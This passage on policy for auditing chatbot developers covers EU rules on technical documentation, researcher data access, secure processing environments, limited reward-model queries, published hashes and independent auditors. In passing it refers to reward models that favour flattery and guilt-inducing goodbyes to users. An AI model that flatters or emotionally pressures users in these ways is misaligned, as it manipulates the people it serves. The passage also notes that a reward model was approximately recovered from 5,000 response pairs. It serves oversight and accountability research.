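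The Act's technical documentation is more relevant because, under Annex XI, it must describe the main design choices in training, the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for. A good description of what the model is optimised for could help show whether a behaviour was intended or accidental. But companies give the documentation to the AI Office and national regulators on request, and outside researchers have no right to see it.

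### Developers' objections

Many of these disclosures carry risks for companies. Rivals could copy a reward model or rater instructions, and preference data can contain users' private conversations. During the drafting of the EU rules, platforms also argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. Weller replied in her talk that the same platforms regularly sell such data.

A secure processing environment addresses much of the risk to secrecy and privacy. The researcher works on computers run by the company or a third party, the operator logs every access, and the data stay where they are. The delegated regulation requires these environments to have enough computing power for the research. It also discourages companies from restricting researchers' analytical tools without the regulator's approval.

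A company can protect itself further by limiting the answers it gives. If the reward interface reports only which of two replies scored higher, each comparison reveals at most one bit, so 1,000 comparisons reveal at most 125 bytes. Those comparisons are enough to estimate how often the reward favours flattery to within about three percentage points. A rival might learn from them what the reward generally favours, but could not reproduce it in detail. The number of comparisons allowed should stay low, since Beigi and colleagues recovered a fair approximation of a reward from 5,000 pairs of responses.

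In meetings with Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025, *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*), some platforms proposed that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them. Pierri and colleagues object that Meta's work with outside academics around the 2020 US election made its platforms look better at limiting misinformation than they normally were. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms, and the research did not disclose this.

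A chatbot company could similarly test a reward model that it had already corrected. To guard against this, the company could publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file, whenever it starts using a new reward model, prompt or set of instructions. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but even a small change to the file changes the hash, so an auditor could later check that the company had supplied the original file. The auditor would still need training logs to confirm that the company had used that file in training.

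Another compromise is to let independent auditors examine confidential records and publish only their findings. An auditor could confirm that a reward favoured guilt-inducing goodbyes and that the rater instructions didn't request them, without releasing either. But companies choose their own auditors under the Digital Services Act (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). An auditor who wants to be hired again may avoid awkward questions.

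Publishing the reports lets others check the auditors' work, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them lengthy, legalistic and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press built a searchable library to help people read them.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure could discourage companies from keeping records. If minutes of launch meetings can prove that managers knew about a harmful behaviour, a cautious lawyer may advise them to stop taking detailed minutes. A legal duty to keep records would help, but it couldn't make people write down what they would rather not discuss. Rater instructions are less vulnerable, because a company can't ask thousands of people to judge replies without telling them what to look for.
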